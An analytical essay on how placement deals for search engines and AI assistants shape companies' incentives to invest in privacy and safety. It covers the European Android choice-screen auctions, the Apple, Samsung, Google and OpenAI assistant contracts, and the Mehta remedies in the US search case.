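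Google has also cited privacy in its own defense. On appeal, it objects that giving rivals some of its search data, as the 2025 remedies require, would expose private information about searchers, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Monopoly Appeal Legal Docs Mention Search Signals*. The objection may be right, but Google has a strong incentive to raise it either way, since withholding the data keeps something valuable from competitors without Google giving anything up. Its choice of how long to store data is a better test of its commitment to privacy, because more privacy would have meant giving something up.

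### Where privacy and AI safety differ

The comparison with Google works best for the data that assistants collect. An AI company must decide how long to store conversations, which it can use to improve its models but which may include medical questions, family quarrels and the contents of an inbox. Google faced much the same choice with less sensitive material. A company whose assistant is the default on millions of phones has a similar reason to store conversations for a long time unless users choose a shorter period in the settings.

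Misuse prevention differs from privacy because it protects people other than the users. Someone who dislikes Google's storage period can shorten it or move to DuckDuckGo, but potential victims of misuse have no such choice. An AI company also can't let users decide whether to keep a misuse filter on, since the people it is meant to stop would be the first to turn it off. If a company gave privacy little attention even though its own users wanted it, protection for strangers is likely to get less, unless the law requires it or the company believes in it.

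In other ways, the comparison with privacy may make the outlook for safety seem too bleak. Google benefited from keeping data, which improved its product and helped it earn money. An AI company gets no comparable benefit from an assistant that sends messages to the wrong person. It would save money on testing but have a worse product. Preventing such failures is more like making search faster, an area where Google did respond to a rival.

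Storing data for a long time also harms no identifiable person on any particular day. The privacy findings, like the search experiments, are therefore a better guide to slow or hidden harms than to accidents that a company expects to become public.

### Neeva's failure

Neeva tried to sell the privacy protection that Google's users said they wanted. Sridhar Ramaswamy, who had run Google's search and advertising products, co-founded the company, which introduced its search engine in 2019. Neeva charged a subscription and showed no advertisements, so it earned nothing from tracking people for advertisers.

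At first, the company answered every query with technology licensed from Bing. By 2022 it was answering about 60% of queries with its own systems, according to finding 14. It closed the search engine in May 2023 and was bought by Snowflake, a business data company.

Cost was one obstacle to building a competing search engine. According to Finding 51, Google estimated in 2020 that Apple would need to spend $10 billion up front and $4 billion a year after that on infrastructure, even if it built only half as much as Google had. Engineering and product management would add $7 billion a year if Apple could manage with a third of Google's spending on them. Neeva built a working product for far less, but it still depended on Bing, its much larger competitor, for two queries in five.

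Reaching users was another obstacle. Mehta asked Ramaswamy why Google paid billions for default placement when it already had the best search engine. Ramaswamy answered that the payments gave Google's partners a very strong reason to change nothing. AdExchanger's *noteworthy nuggets from the 286 page search antitrust ruling against google* reported that Mehta found him "a particularly compelling witness". Mehta also found that investors had avoided new search companies because of the resources needed to build one and make money from it.

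Ramaswamy had an interest in that explanation, since it puts much of the blame for his company's failure on Google. Neeva also asked people to pay for something they could get free, and it closed six months after ChatGPT appeared, so its failure alone can't show which obstacle mattered most. DuckDuckGo offered privacy without a subscription and survived, though its share stayed at about 2%.

An AI company that tried to win customers with a safer assistant would probably raise money more easily than Neeva did, but it would still have to persuade people whose phones already had an assistant to try another.

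## The European auctions for places on Android's search choice screen

In 2020 and 2021, search engines bid for places on a choice screen where users of new Android phones in Europe picked their default search engine. Google published the winners, so the auctions offer a rare public record of who wins when a distributor sells placement to the highest bidders. One losing bidder said it could not pay enough because it protected its users' privacy.

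### How the auctions worked

In July 2018 the European Commission fined Google €4.34 billion after finding that it had illegally required phone makers to install its search app and Chrome browser if they wanted its Play app store. In August 2019 Google announced a choice screen as part of its response. From March 2020, people setting up a new Android phone would have to pick one of four search engines. Their choice would set the default engine for Chrome and the home screen search box, and install that engine's app, according to the payments news site PYMNTS.

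Google always kept one of the four places. It held a separate auction in each of 31 countries for the other three: the 27 members of the European Union, Britain, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. Each search engine bid an amount it would pay each time a user picked it. The three highest bidders appeared on the screen and paid the fourth-highest bid, but only when a user picked them.

### Paying per install or per appearance

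*Choice Screen Auctions* (Ostrovsky, 2020) showed that the winner can depend on whether engines pay for each user who picks them ("per install") or each time they appear on a screen ("per appearance"). In the paper's example, two engines compete for a single place beside Google. Engine A would attract 10% of people and earn $10 from each, while engine B would attract 1% and earn $20 from each. The table applies these figures to 1,000 new phones.

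| Rule | A's bid | B's bid | Winner | Winner's users | Winner's payment | Google's users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per install | $10 per user | $20 per user | B | 10 | $100 | 990 |
| Per appearance | $1 per phone | $0.20 per phone | A | 100 | $200 | 900 |

B wins the per-install auction even though A would earn five times as much from the place. B's unpopularity doesn't lower its bid, because B pays only for the users it gets. In a per-appearance auction, an engine's bid depends on its revenue per user multiplied by its chance of being picked, so popularity counts as much as revenue per user.

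The per-install rule can also benefit Google, which competes with the bidders. In the example, Google collects $100 less from the winner but keeps 90 more users, so it gains overall if each user is worth more than about $1.11 to it. This doesn't prove that Google chose the rule for that reason. Paying per install is also less risky for a small engine that can't predict how many people will pick it.

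### Why more bidders make the distortion worse

A search engine can often become more popular by giving up some revenue per user, for instance by showing fewer advertisements or collecting less data. Suppose an engine earns $10 per user, and a new privacy feature would reduce this to $9 but attract 15% more users. For every 100 current users, its revenue would rise from $1,000 to $1,035.

In a per-appearance auction, the feature is still worth adding because the engine pays the same amount however many people pick it. In a per-install auction, whether it is worth adding depends on the price. At $2 per user, the engine keeps $800 from 100 users without the feature and $805 from 115 users with it. At $8 per user, it keeps $200 without the feature and $115 with it, because the feature's $1 cost per user is half of the $2 the engine would otherwise keep. The feature raises the engine's profit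 only if the price is below about $2.33, and more bidders tend to push the price up. Adding the feature also lowers the most the engine can afford to bid from $10 to $9 per user, so it might lose the place.

In Ostrovsky's formal version, each engine has a fixed potential, *t*, to divide between popularity and revenue per user. It puts *t*/2 into popularity in a per-appearance auction, however many rivals it has, but only *t*/(*n* + 1) in a per-install auction with *n* bidders. The table shows how often users would pick the winner under these formulas, assuming that potential is spread evenly between 0 and 1.

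| Number of bidders | Per install | Per appearance |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 22% | 33% |
| 5 | 14% | 42% |
| 10 | 8% | 45% |

More competition therefore produces a more popular winner under one rule and a less popular one under the other. The model has one place for sale instead of three, which Ostrovsky says doesn't change the conclusions. It also assumes that engines can redesign their products before they bid.

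### Who won

DuckDuckGo and Info.com won places in all 31 countries in the first round, according to gHacks' *DuckDuckGo is the clear winner of Google's first Android search provider auction*. Bing won a place only in Britain.

Ostrovsky compared the winners of the first three rounds with data from Google's app store in September 2020. In the table, "average reach" is the population of the countries where an engine won a place, averaged over the three rounds. The 31 countries have 519 million people in total.

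| Search engine | Average reach (millions) | App installs worldwide | User rating out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Info.com | 519.4 | 10,000–50,000 | Too few ratings |
| DuckDuckGo | 350.1 | 10–50 million | 4.7 |
| PrivacyWall | 326.4 | 10,000–50,000 | 3.9 |
| Bing | 154.1 | 10–50 million | 4.5 |
| GMX | 110.4 | 5,000–10,000 | Too few ratings |
| Qwant | 70.8 | 1–5 million | 3.9 |
| Yandex | 60.2 | 100–500 million | 4.5 |
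| Seznam | 16.2 | 1–5 million | 4.1 |
| Givero | 1.9 | 100–500 | Too few ratings |
| Ecosia | 0.7 | 5–10 million | 4.6 |

Three of the five most successful bidders had fewer than 50,000 installs each, and the engines with the best ratings didn't consistently win more places. Info.com won everywhere again in the fourth round, in December 2020. By the time Ostrovsky updated his paper in 2021, Info.com's app had about 100,000 installs, 74 reviews and one of the lowest ratings of any participant.

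These results fit the model but don't confirm it, because Ostrovsky couldn't observe how much each engine earned per user. Worldwide installs are also a rough guide to popularity in Europe. Most of Yandex's users, for example, live in Russia and other former Soviet countries.

Bing's early absence has another possible explanation. Search Engine Land's *Google's search choice screen had virtually no effect on search market share* suggested that a popular engine may pay for people who would have chosen it anyway. That would give it reason to bid less than its full revenue per user, as in the general theory of bidding for a default. Bing did win places in 13 countries in the third round and 11 in the fourth.

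### DuckDuckGo and Ecosia

After winning in the first round, DuckDuckGo predicted that engines making more money from personal data would soon outbid it. It won everywhere again in the second round. In the third it kept its place only in Bulgaria, Croatia, Iceland and Liechtenstein, which have about 2% of the 31 countries' population. DuckDuckGo was profitable but said it had lost "because we choose to not maximize our profits by exploiting our users". Its commitment to privacy and fewer distractions meant that it earned less per search and so bid less.

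DuckDuckGo gave two reasons for lasting as long as it did. It believed that prices stayed low in the early rounds because some eligible companies had submitted their paperwork too late to take part. It also lacked data on what a place was worth until the third round, when it bid only what it could sustain. The first reason fits the prediction that low-revenue engines lose as competition increases. The second suggests that DuckDuckGo had bid too much in earlier rounds.

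Ecosia, a non-profit search engine in Berlin that spends its profits on planting trees, boycotted the first auction, saying it would rather pay for trees than for "an unnecessary bidding war" (Ecosia, 2020). It joined in July 2020, after the pandemic had reduced its revenue, and won a place in one small country in each of the two rounds it entered. Its experience is weaker evidence about protective features than DuckDuckGo's, because planting trees reduces what Ecosia is willing to spend on bidding but not what it earns from a search.

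Both companies were campaigning for a free choice screen, so they had an interest in blaming the auction. One result also complicates DuckDuckGo's account. PrivacyWall, whose name suggests a private search engine, won places in 11 countries in the first round and expanded greatly in the next two. It may have protected privacy and still earned enough to win, or it may have been less private than its name suggests. The auction results don't show which is true, and users choosing from a list of four names couldn't tell.

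A 2023 version of *Competition and Defaults in Online Search*, by the economists Francesco Decarolis, Muxin Li and Filippo Paternollo, tested the link between privacy and winning more directly. It scored search engines on their privacy policies and counted the auctions each one won. The privacy score didn't predict success, but engines that already had a larger share of a country's desktop searches won more often there.

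This is weak evidence against DuckDuckGo's explanation. The test covered only six engines, so a single unusual one could hide a real effect. It also left out Info.com, PrivacyWall, GMX and Givero, whose market shares were too small to appear in the data. Ostrovsky's argument relies mainly on these obscure winners.

### The end of the auctions

In October 2020, DuckDuckGo, Ecosia, Lilo, Qwant and Seznam published an open letter to Google and the Commission objecting to the auctions. After further feedback from the Commission, Google announced in a June 2021 statement, quoted by Ostrovsky, that it would make the screen free for search engines. Since September 2021 the screen has listed up to 12 engines. The five most popular in each country, including Google, appear at the top in random order, and Google fills the remaining places at random from other eligible engines.

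Ostrovsky had proposed keeping the auctions but multiplying each bid by the engine's chance of being picked, as search engines commonly do when they sell advertisements. Google could have estimated those chances by showing randomly selected engines on a small fraction of phones. Under the free system, an engine can no longer lose its place for earning less per user, but a new engine appears only by luck until it becomes popular.

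### What happened to market shares

The European choice screen reduced Google's share of mobile searches by less than one percentage point, according to the 2025 version of a study by Decarolis and colleagues. They compared Google's share in the affected countries with its share elsewhere, before and after each change. In their appendix, they found that the loss was about 0.35 points during the auctions alone and that the switch to a free screen made no significant difference.

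One reason is that only people with new Android phones saw the screen. By late 2021 it had reached about a third of the Android phones in use. But Decarolis and colleagues estimated that about 95% of people who saw it picked Google, compared with a market share of nearly 99% before. The estimate depends on assumptions about how quickly people replace their phones. Even so, it casts doubt on DuckDuckGo's prediction that Google's mobile share would fall by about 20%.

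Russia introduced a choice screen in 2017, after its competition authority found that Google had broken the law in a similar way. Google's share there fell by more than ten percentage points. The Russian screen appeared on existing phones as well as new ones, and it always included Yandex, a well-known local engine that already had about 30% of mobile searches. In a VoxEU summary of their work, Decarolis and colleagues emphasised that a choice screen has little effect without a strong challenger. When they simulated a European screen that reached every Android phone, or one that always showed Google's largest rival, Google's share fell by only about three points in each case.

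Turkey had no choice screen, but its competition authority made Google stop requiring phone makers to set Google Search as the default, and in 2020 Huawei made Yandex the default on its phones there. Decarolis and colleagues estimate that Google's market share fell by more than ten percentage points in Turkey too. Yandex's own data show no such fall, but they consider those data less reliable, partly because Yandex changed how it counted around that time. If their estimate is right, a rival that few people used before can gain far more from becoming the default than from appearing on a choice screen.

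### Protective features and the price of placement

The auctions offer some evidence that a company can lose placement because it protects its users in a way that reduces revenue, but they don't show that selling placement makes companies protect users less. DuckDuckGo kept its privacy policy and gave up its places. Ostrovsky had no direct evidence that any engine changed its product in response to the auctions, though he noted that less than a year might be too short for such changes to appear. Nobody measured what the bidders spent on privacy before and after the auctions.

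The engines also had little reason to redesign their products for these auctions. If about 5% of people with new phones chose something other than Google, three rivals were competing for very few users. The default assistant spot on a popular phone would be worth much more, so an AI company might change its product to win it, even though the search engines didn't.

How closely the auctions resemble a sale of assistant placement depends on what the AI company pays for. Google pays a fixed monthly amount for each Samsung phone with Gemini installed, whether or not the owner uses it, which is closer to paying per appearance. Under a contract like that, a safety feature that lowers revenue per user can still be worthwhile if it attracts enough users. A fee for each person who starts using an assistant would recreate the distortion in the European auctions.

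Changing the payment rule would not give companies more incentive to invest in protection that users can't see. A misuse filter that raises the cost of serving each user but attracts no new users lowers a company's highest bid by the same percentage under either rule.

Protecting privacy also lowers a search company's bids in a way that much AI safety work may not. DuckDuckGo's policy reduces what it earns from every search, and an AI company would lose revenue in a similar way if it declined to use private conversations for advertising. Testing a model before release, however, is mostly a fixed cost, so it needn't lower the company's bid.

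Unlike the companies now competing to supply assistants, most of the bidders were small search engines for which a bidding war was a serious expense. A large AI company could use its investors' money to bid more than its current revenue per user, but a less careful rival with equally patient investors could still outbid it.

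## Assistant placement deals from 2024 to 2026

Phone makers choose assistants in private negotiations, so there is no public list of winners like the one Google published for its European auctions. Public information about the deals comes from court cases, company statements and reporters' anonymous sources. The table covers the five main arrangements.

| Deal | Who pays | Position | Length | Exclusive? | Reason given in public |
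|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in Apple Intelligence | OpenAI gives Apple a cut of new subscriptions | Optional helper behind Siri | Secret | No, according to Apple | Little detail |
| Gemini on Samsung phones | Google pays a monthly fee per phone and a revenue share | Installed app, opened by the side button | At least two years from January 2025 | No | None |
| Perplexity and Copilot on Motorola phones | Secret | Installed apps | Secret | No | None |
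| Perplexity on Samsung's Galaxy S26 | Secret | Installed app with its own wake word | Secret | No | More choice for users |
| Gemini models behind Siri | Apple reportedly pays Google about $1 billion a year | Hidden inside Apple's own assistant | "Multi-year" | No, according to press reports | Capability |

### ChatGPT inside Siri

Apple and OpenAI announced their partnership in June 2024, and ChatGPT reached iPhones that December as part of Apple Intelligence, Apple's collection of AI features. Neither company paid the other for the deal, but Apple takes a cut of new subscriptions that OpenAI sells through Apple devices, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reportedly mulls taking Apple to court over ChatGPT's Siri integration* (2026). OpenAI hoped the deal would bring in billions of dollars a year.

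According to The Next Web's *OpenAI is preparing to sue Apple over a partnership*, Apple had compared the ChatGPT opportunity to its search deal with Google, but ChatGPT's position was much weaker than a default. Users had to say "ChatGPT" to Siri to reach it, and its answers appeared in small windows with limited information. OpenAI's studies found that people overwhelmingly preferred the separate ChatGPT app.

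In a court filing made public in September 2026, OpenAI called the integration "dramatically underperforming", according to TechRadar's *'Apple Intelligence saw minimal usage'*. 凤凰网's *关系是这样破裂的？* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Financial Times report, reports that OpenAI had lowered its forecast of weekly users a month after the launch.

OpenAI had reasons to play down the benefits of its deal with Apple. Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, had sued both companies in August 2025, claiming that the deal stifled competition. OpenAI had also considered accusing Apple of breaking the contract. But OpenAI lowered its forecast before either dispute began, which suggests that it was truly disappointed.

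OpenAI also came to believe that Apple's small windows had damaged its brand by making ChatGPT look less capable than it was. An AI company gains less from making its answers safer if the phone maker decides how much of each answer users see. For example, ChatGPT might add a warning to its advice about a drug, and the phone might cut the warning off.

According to the filing, OpenAI's executives also worried that Apple would move quickly to find another AI partner, and that OpenAI would lose its chance to reach Apple's users first. That worry gives a company a reason to release features early, though no public evidence shows that OpenAI shortened its testing.

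In its complaint, xAI (2025) called the deal exclusive. PYMNTS reported that Apple replied that the deal was "expressly not exclusive". The contract may have let Apple add other chatbots, but in a June 2026 test version of Apple's software, ChatGPT was still the only one Siri users could choose.

### Gemini and its rivals on Android phones

Google's contract with Samsung is the clearest example of a company paying for assistant placement. Fitzgerald, a Google vice president, testified that the contract would run for at least two years, but a US judgment has since limited such agreements to one year. The fee Google pays per phone is secret.

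Motorola's 2025 phones came with the assistants Gemini, Perplexity and Microsoft Copilot. Perplexity's position on those phones was much weaker than the one Samsung gave it a year later. Neither phone maker has said publicly that it compared the assistants' safety.

A phone maker with two assistants can compare them in daily use, and small design decisions can move users from one to the other. A November 2026 test version of Samsung's software can automatically send an assistant a prompt, for instance to read out the news each morning. *Samsung quietly expands Modes and Routines with AI and 7 presets* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that Perplexity answers aloud without a tap, but Gemini waits for the user to tap the screen because Google's app blocks Samsung's automatic request.

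Google may have blocked the request for safety, because a required tap stops other software from giving the assistant instructions that the user hasn't seen. If so, Google accepted a less convenient product, since Samsung's news briefing works hands-free only for people who switch to Perplexity. But Google might equally have wanted to keep control over how people reach Gemini.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met 50 Samsung executives in South Korea in late October 2026, according to *Sam Altman shared his vision of 'the next version of the smartphone'* (Matei, 2026). Altman would like to build such a phone with Samsung, but most of what they discussed is not public.

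### Apple's choice of Gemini

In January 2026, Apple and Google announced that Gemini would become the basis of Apple's own AI models. Apple gave capability as its only reason in the joint statement (Google, 2026). The companies didn't disclose the price. Bloomberg had earlier reported that Apple planned to pay about $1 billion a year, according to Bloomberg Law's *Apple, Google Confirm Multiyear Deal for AI Technology, Siri* (2026).

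Other details come from press reports collected in *Apple's Foundation Models Will Be Gemini*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Apple is buying a cloud computing service rather than a licence. It can train Google's models further for its own purposes and controls how its apps present the models' answers.

The public terms cover privacy but not safety. The companies said Apple Intelligence would keep running on Apple's devices and on Private Cloud Compute, Apple's system of servers for AI requests. Google also confirmed that it would not receive Apple's user data, according to AppleInsider. The joint statement does not mention safety tests, misuse or what happens after a serious failure.

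Privacy may have influenced Apple's choice more than the statement suggests. Hamza Mudassir, who teaches strategy at the University of Cambridge, suggested to Kahn and Nolan that because Google owns its cloud, it could offer privacy guarantees that OpenAI and Anthropic couldn't match. The Next Web reported that Apple had also been concerned about OpenAI's privacy practices. However, OpenAI had declined to supply the model, so its absence is weak evidence of how Apple ranked it against Google.

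Apple's earlier delays are better evidence that it will sometimes put reliability before speed. In June 2025 it said it had postponed a Siri update, announced a year earlier, because the system fell short of its quality standards. The delay was expensive, because Apple later agreed to pay $250 million to settle the class action over its early advertising of AI features. That cost might make Apple more careful about what it advertises, or less patient with further delays.

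### What iPhone users can change

Before Apple presented iOS 27, its new iPhone software, MacRumors' *iOS 27 Will Let You Pick Claude or Gemini Instead of ChatGPT* (2026) reported that users would be able to choose any AI service that supported a new feature called Extensions. Pritchard's *WWDC 2026 was Apple's AI renaissance* (2026) noted that Apple left that choice out of its June announcement. In the test version released that month, the Siri app opened on Siri. Mendes's *Siri AI app lets users easily switch between Siri and ChatGPT* (2026) reported that users could switch to ChatGPT by holding down the text field and choosing from a menu.

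Apple released iOS 27 to the public in mid-September. A developer then found code that would let Anthropic's assistant, Claude, appear in Siri the same way ChatGPT does, according to MacRumors' *Apple's Siri AI Can Be Swapped Out for Claude, ChatGPT, Code Shows* (2026). In *iOS 27 code shows you may be able to replace Siri AI*, Lovejoy (2026) took the code to mean that at least some people would be able to replace Siri. But companies often write code for features they delay or never release.

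According to OpenAI's *Setting up ChatGPT with Apple Intelligence*, iOS 27 users can turn on ChatGPT as an extension but must ask for it explicitly each time. The extension adds a second assistant to the phone and leaves the Gemini-based model behind Siri in place.

Apple has also tightened its rules on sending requests to ChatGPT. In iOS 26, users could turn off the confirmation step for text requests. With the new Siri they can't, so nothing goes to OpenAI unless the user asks for it. The rule prevents people from sharing private information by accident, but it also means Apple's own assistant handles more questions. An outsider can't tell which effect Apple cared about more.

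### How the reversal of payment changes incentives

Google pays Apple about $20 billion a year for search, while Apple pays Google about $1 billion a year for the model behind Siri. Which company pays depends largely on who collects money from users. Google earns advertising revenue from search but earns nothing similar from Siri, so it charges Apple a fee, and Apple recovers the cost by selling phones. If Google later earned money from purchases that people make through Siri, as Kahn and Nolan think possible, the fee could shrink, or Google could end up paying Apple.

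Whether Google pays for placement or is paid to supply the assistant doesn't by itself change its incentive to invest in safety. A costly filter lowers what a bidder can pay and raises the fee a supplier must charge, so a rival without the filter has the same advantage in both cases.

The size of the payment may matter more. Spread over roughly 1.5 billion iPhone users, Apple's fee comes to about 67 cents per person a year, compared with about $13 for search. A safety measure that cost 10 cents per person would use 15% of the fee but less than 1% of the search payment. The fee per user of the new Siri is higher, because many older iPhones can't run it. *Apple's Foundation Models Will Be Gemini* attributes the low price to Apple's skill in playing Google, OpenAI and Anthropic against each other. Such bargaining leaves a supplier with less money for Siri-specific safety work, though most of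 the work that makes Gemini safer also benefits Google's other products.

Phone makers that pay for an assistant also look for different things than those that earn a share of its revenue. Samsung gets a revenue share, so it may accept an assistant that annoys its customers a little but earns more. Apple gets no revenue share from the model behind Siri, and it wants a useful, reliable assistant for a low fee because a better Siri helps it sell iPhones.

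Apple also takes more of the blame than Google when something goes wrong, since Siri carries Apple's name. It therefore has a strong reason to prevent failures that users notice, and it can prevent some of them itself by training the model further or limiting what Siri may do without asking.

Google's incentive is weaker and less direct. Few people will stop using Gemini because Siri made a mistake. Google suffers only if Apple demands a lower fee, makes Google pay for the damage or chooses another supplier when the contract ends. The threat of being replaced may weaken over time. Singh, in Bloomberg Government, asked whether Apple would still want to build or support a competing model once it had Google's. Without a credible alternative, Apple would find it harder to insist on safety improvements.

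Apple and Google may both struggle to catch misuse of Siri. AI companies often search their usage records for signs that someone is using a model to plan a crime. Google can't do this for Siri if it receives no user data, and Apple designed Private Cloud Compute so that its own staff can't read people's requests. This protects privacy, but preventing misuse then depends mainly on the model's refusals and on automatic filters. The public terms don't show which company is responsible for either.

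### Distributors that acted on safety

In January 2025, Apple suspended its AI summaries of alerts from news and entertainment apps over false information. About a month earlier, the BBC had complained about a summary that carried its name and the false claim that a murder suspect had shot himself.

Apple's decision shows that a phone maker will remove an AI feature that embarrasses it. But the mistake was easy to prove, and the complaint came from one of the world's best-known broadcasters. The feature was also Apple's own, so Apple could remove it without breaking a contract or displacing a supplier.

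The case of Grok, xAI's assistant, involved much more serious harm to people who had not chosen to use the product. In January 2026, after people had used Grok to make sexualised images of women and children, three US senators asked Apple and Google to remove both Grok and X, Musk's social network, from their app stores. The two companies may have put pressure on xAI in private, but they kept the apps available during the controversy, even though removal was their strongest power.

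Removing Grok from an app store would take it away from people who want it, and Apple and Google might have feared a lawsuit or a political fight. Refusing to make an assistant the default is easier, because the phone maker can choose another one without explaining why. The Grok case therefore doesn't show that Apple would ignore misuse when choosing a partner for Siri.

Apple has defended its right to consider safety in that choice. When it asked a court to dismiss xAI's lawsuit, it argued that it didn't have to work with every chatbot "regardless of quality, privacy or safety considerations", according to MacRumors' *Apple Files Motion to Dismiss xAI Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Deal* (2025). The same sentence listed technical feasibility and commercial terms, and Apple could have made this legal argument without ever comparing the safety of Grok and ChatGPT.

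The lawsuit might have revealed how Apple made its decision, but xAI dropped its claims against Apple in September 2026. The companies disclosed no terms (Constantin, 2026, *xAI dismisses its Apple claims, with no terms disclosed*), so nobody outside the settlement knows whether Apple promised Grok a place on the iPhone. 凤凰网 reported that OpenAI, which xAI is still suing, has asked the court to make the terms public.

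### How much placement is worth

ChatGPT became the leading chatbot with almost no help from defaults. OpenAI estimated that ChatGPT had about 85% of the US market in December 2024, the month it arrived in Siri, and that Gemini had 7%. In its August 2025 lawsuit, xAI put OpenAI's share at 80%, according to JURIST's *X targets Apple and OpenAI in antitrust lawsuit*, and Grok's at no more than a few percent. The two estimates may count different things, and xAI had an interest in making OpenAI look dominant.

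ChatGPT's lead has since narrowed. OpenAI said in its September 2026 filing that its market share had been falling as Google, Anthropic, Meta and Grok won users. Google, Meta and Musk's companies can promote their assistants through products people already use. Anthropic has no comparable position on phones, so placement can't explain all of the change.

Assistants built into popular products have had mixed results. Meta puts Meta AI inside WhatsApp, Instagram and Facebook, and said in May 2025 that the assistant had a billion monthly users. Microsoft includes Copilot in Windows, which runs on more than a billion devices, but in October 2025 the company counted about 150 million monthly users across all its Copilot products, including those for office work and programming.

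These figures are a rough guide at best. A monthly count includes people who opened an assistant once, perhaps by accident, so Meta's billion monthly users aren't comparable with the 800 million people who used ChatGPT weekly in early 2026. The difference between Meta and Microsoft may also come from their products. People open WhatsApp many times a day, while someone at a computer can reach ChatGPT in a browser as easily as Copilot.

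ChatGPT's poor results in Siri show that a weak position brings few users, but they don't show that defaults are worth little. iPhone owners had to turn ChatGPT on and ask for it by name. In the search experiments, by contrast, people kept using Bing because it answered their queries unless they switched. The Siri results are therefore much weaker evidence of what Samsung's side button is worth.

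ChatGPT's early success matters for safety because an AI company that can reach hundreds of millions of people through its own app doesn't depend on winning a phone maker's contract, so it can miss a deadline to do more testing. The company would depend more on such contracts if people came to want assistants that read their messages and control their apps, and only the default assistant could do so.

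OpenAI seems to expect phones to matter. It bought io, a device company co-founded by the former Apple designer Jony Ive, for $6.5 billion. It is also reportedly working with a subsidiary of the manufacturer Foxconn on its first smartphone (Shaik, 2026, *OpenAI's smartphone could challenge Samsung Galaxy phones*). Apple sued OpenAI in July 2026, accusing it of using stolen trade secrets to "jumpstart its hardware efforts" (Zimmermann, 2026, *Apple sues OpenAI over 'pervasive' theft of trade secrets*).

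An AI company that sold its own phone would lose customers for both products if its assistant failed badly, so it would have a stronger reason to prevent visible accidents. But no separate phone maker would test the assistant before making it the default, or be able to replace it.

### What secret contracts hide

It is unclear from the joint statement whether Apple required Google to pass safety tests, report serious incidents and pay for any damage, or asked only for privacy and performance. Apple may have kept any safety terms private, as it did the price.

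If Apple could cancel its $1 billion contract after a serious accident, Google could have a lot to gain from extra testing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the testing would cut the chance of such an accident from 3% to 1% a year. It would then protect $20 million a year in expected fees. If Apple had no right to cancel, Google would have much less to gain until the contract came up for renewal.

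The fee per phone in Samsung's contract is not public, so outsiders cannot work out how much of Gemini's revenue goes to Samsung, or whether the payments leave Google with less to spend on safety. Details of the offers that Samsung rejected would be even more useful. If it had turned down more money from Microsoft, Meta or OpenAI because it considered Gemini safer, the difference between the offers would show the minimum that Samsung was willing to give up for safety. No phone maker is publicly known to have rejected a higher offer for this reason.

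## American and European rules on placement, and the safety case against open access

A phone maker in the United States or the European Union may choose its default assistant without considering safety. To increase competition, an American judgment limits the contracts Google can use to win default placement, and a European decision requires Google to open Android to rival assistants. Safety comes up mainly in Europe, where Google and Apple argue that opening their systems would put users at risk.

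### What Google may buy

In September 2025, Judge Mehta decided how Google had to change its conduct after losing the search case. His opinion for the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia covers the Gemini app and Google Assistant as well as Search and Chrome. Google may not:

- require a phone maker to install or feature any of these products in order to license another Google app, such as the Play app store
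- make payment for placing one product depend on placing another
- make payment depend on keeping a product in place for more than a year
- stop a partner from offering a rival search engine, browser or AI product.

Samsung could therefore make its side button open Perplexity and still collect Google's payments for search. It could also choose one assistant for its expensive phones and another for its cheap ones.

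Google doesn't have to show users a choice screen. Mehta wrote that courts should avoid dictating how companies design products, and that nobody had shown that choice screens increase competition among search engines. The judgment lasts six years, and a technical committee helps enforce it.

The two sides then argued over what the opinion meant and proposed competing judgments, according to Winston & Strawn's *Antitrust Remedies in United States v. Google* (2025). Mehta issued the final judgment on December 5, 2025, and sided with the Justice Department on contract length, as Bloomberg Law's *Google Must Limit Default Contracts to One Year, Judge Rules* (2025) reported. The text on the US Department of Justice website requires any agreement in which Google gives something of value for placement to end within a year of signing. The limit applies to placement in the United States, so Google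 can still sign longer contracts elsewhere.

### Why the judge covered AI but allowed payments

The trial had been about search, but Google conceded that the court could restrict how it distributes Gemini. Mehta wanted to stop Google from using "the same anticompetitive playbook" for AI. But Google objected to a separate part of the remedy, which lets AI companies receive some of its search data. Mehta overruled the objection because chatbots and search engines both answer a wide range of questions, which makes chatbots a possible threat to Google's dominance. Apple's Eddy Cue had testified that Google searches in the Safari browser had fallen for the first time in 22 years, probably because of chatbots.

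Mehta thought the reasons for banning payments were sound. Without Google's money, distributors would have to look to other search engines for revenue, and Apple might build its own. He refused the ban mainly because it could hurt the distributors. Under a ban, they could keep Google as the default for no payment, saving Google billions of dollars a year, or take less money from a weaker search engine. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, feared going out of business. A Samsung executive testified that the company might have to raise prices or remove features from its phones.

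He also cited the simulation by Allcott and colleagues, in which a Bing default harmed inattentive users who preferred Google. He expected AI companies to be stronger rivals than earlier search companies, because investors were putting hundreds of billions of dollars into AI. He said he would reconsider a ban if competition didn't recover.

Safety played no part in this reasoning, but a payment ban could affect safety. A phone maker that received no placement payments could choose a safer assistant without giving up a larger payment from a less careful company. But it might still choose based on capability, as Apple said it did for Siri.

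Mehta mentioned a milder option, which would let Google pay for distribution but not for default placement. He had too little evidence to assess it. If Google paid a share of revenue, a phone maker would still earn more by making Gemini the default, because more people would use Gemini. A fixed fee per phone would not create that incentive.

### How one-year contracts cut both ways

Mehta limited the length of contracts because rivals couldn't win a default while Google's partners were bound for several years. The limit also changes how soon Google can lose its position after a safety failure. Suppose an assistant leaks users' messages three months into a contract. The phone maker can replace it nine months later if the contract lasts one year, but has to wait almost three years if the contract lasts three years and can't be cancelled. By then, its customers may have forgotten the leak.

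Short contracts also make some safety work less profitable. Suppose a project costs $30 million and keeps users who bring in $12 million a year for three years, but only while the company holds the default. Under a three-year contract, the project earns $36 million and is worth doing. Under one-year contracts, revenue in the second and third years depends on renewal. If the company has a 50% chance of renewal each time, it can expect only $21 million. The project pays for itself only if the chance of renewal is above about 82%.

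By contrast, a new feature that costs $10 million and earns $12 million in its first year is worth adding under either contract. Shorter contracts therefore favour improvements that pay off quickly.

Which effect is stronger depends on why phone makers renew. If they look closely at an assistant's safety record, the $30 million project might raise the chance of renewal from 50% to 90%. It would then earn more than it cost, even before counting the value of keeping the default. If phone makers care mainly about money and new features, the project does little to improve the chance of renewal, and the company has less reason to pay for it.

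Annual contracts also reduce the loss from missing a deadline, since a company that delays a release to finish testing might lose one year of placement instead of three.

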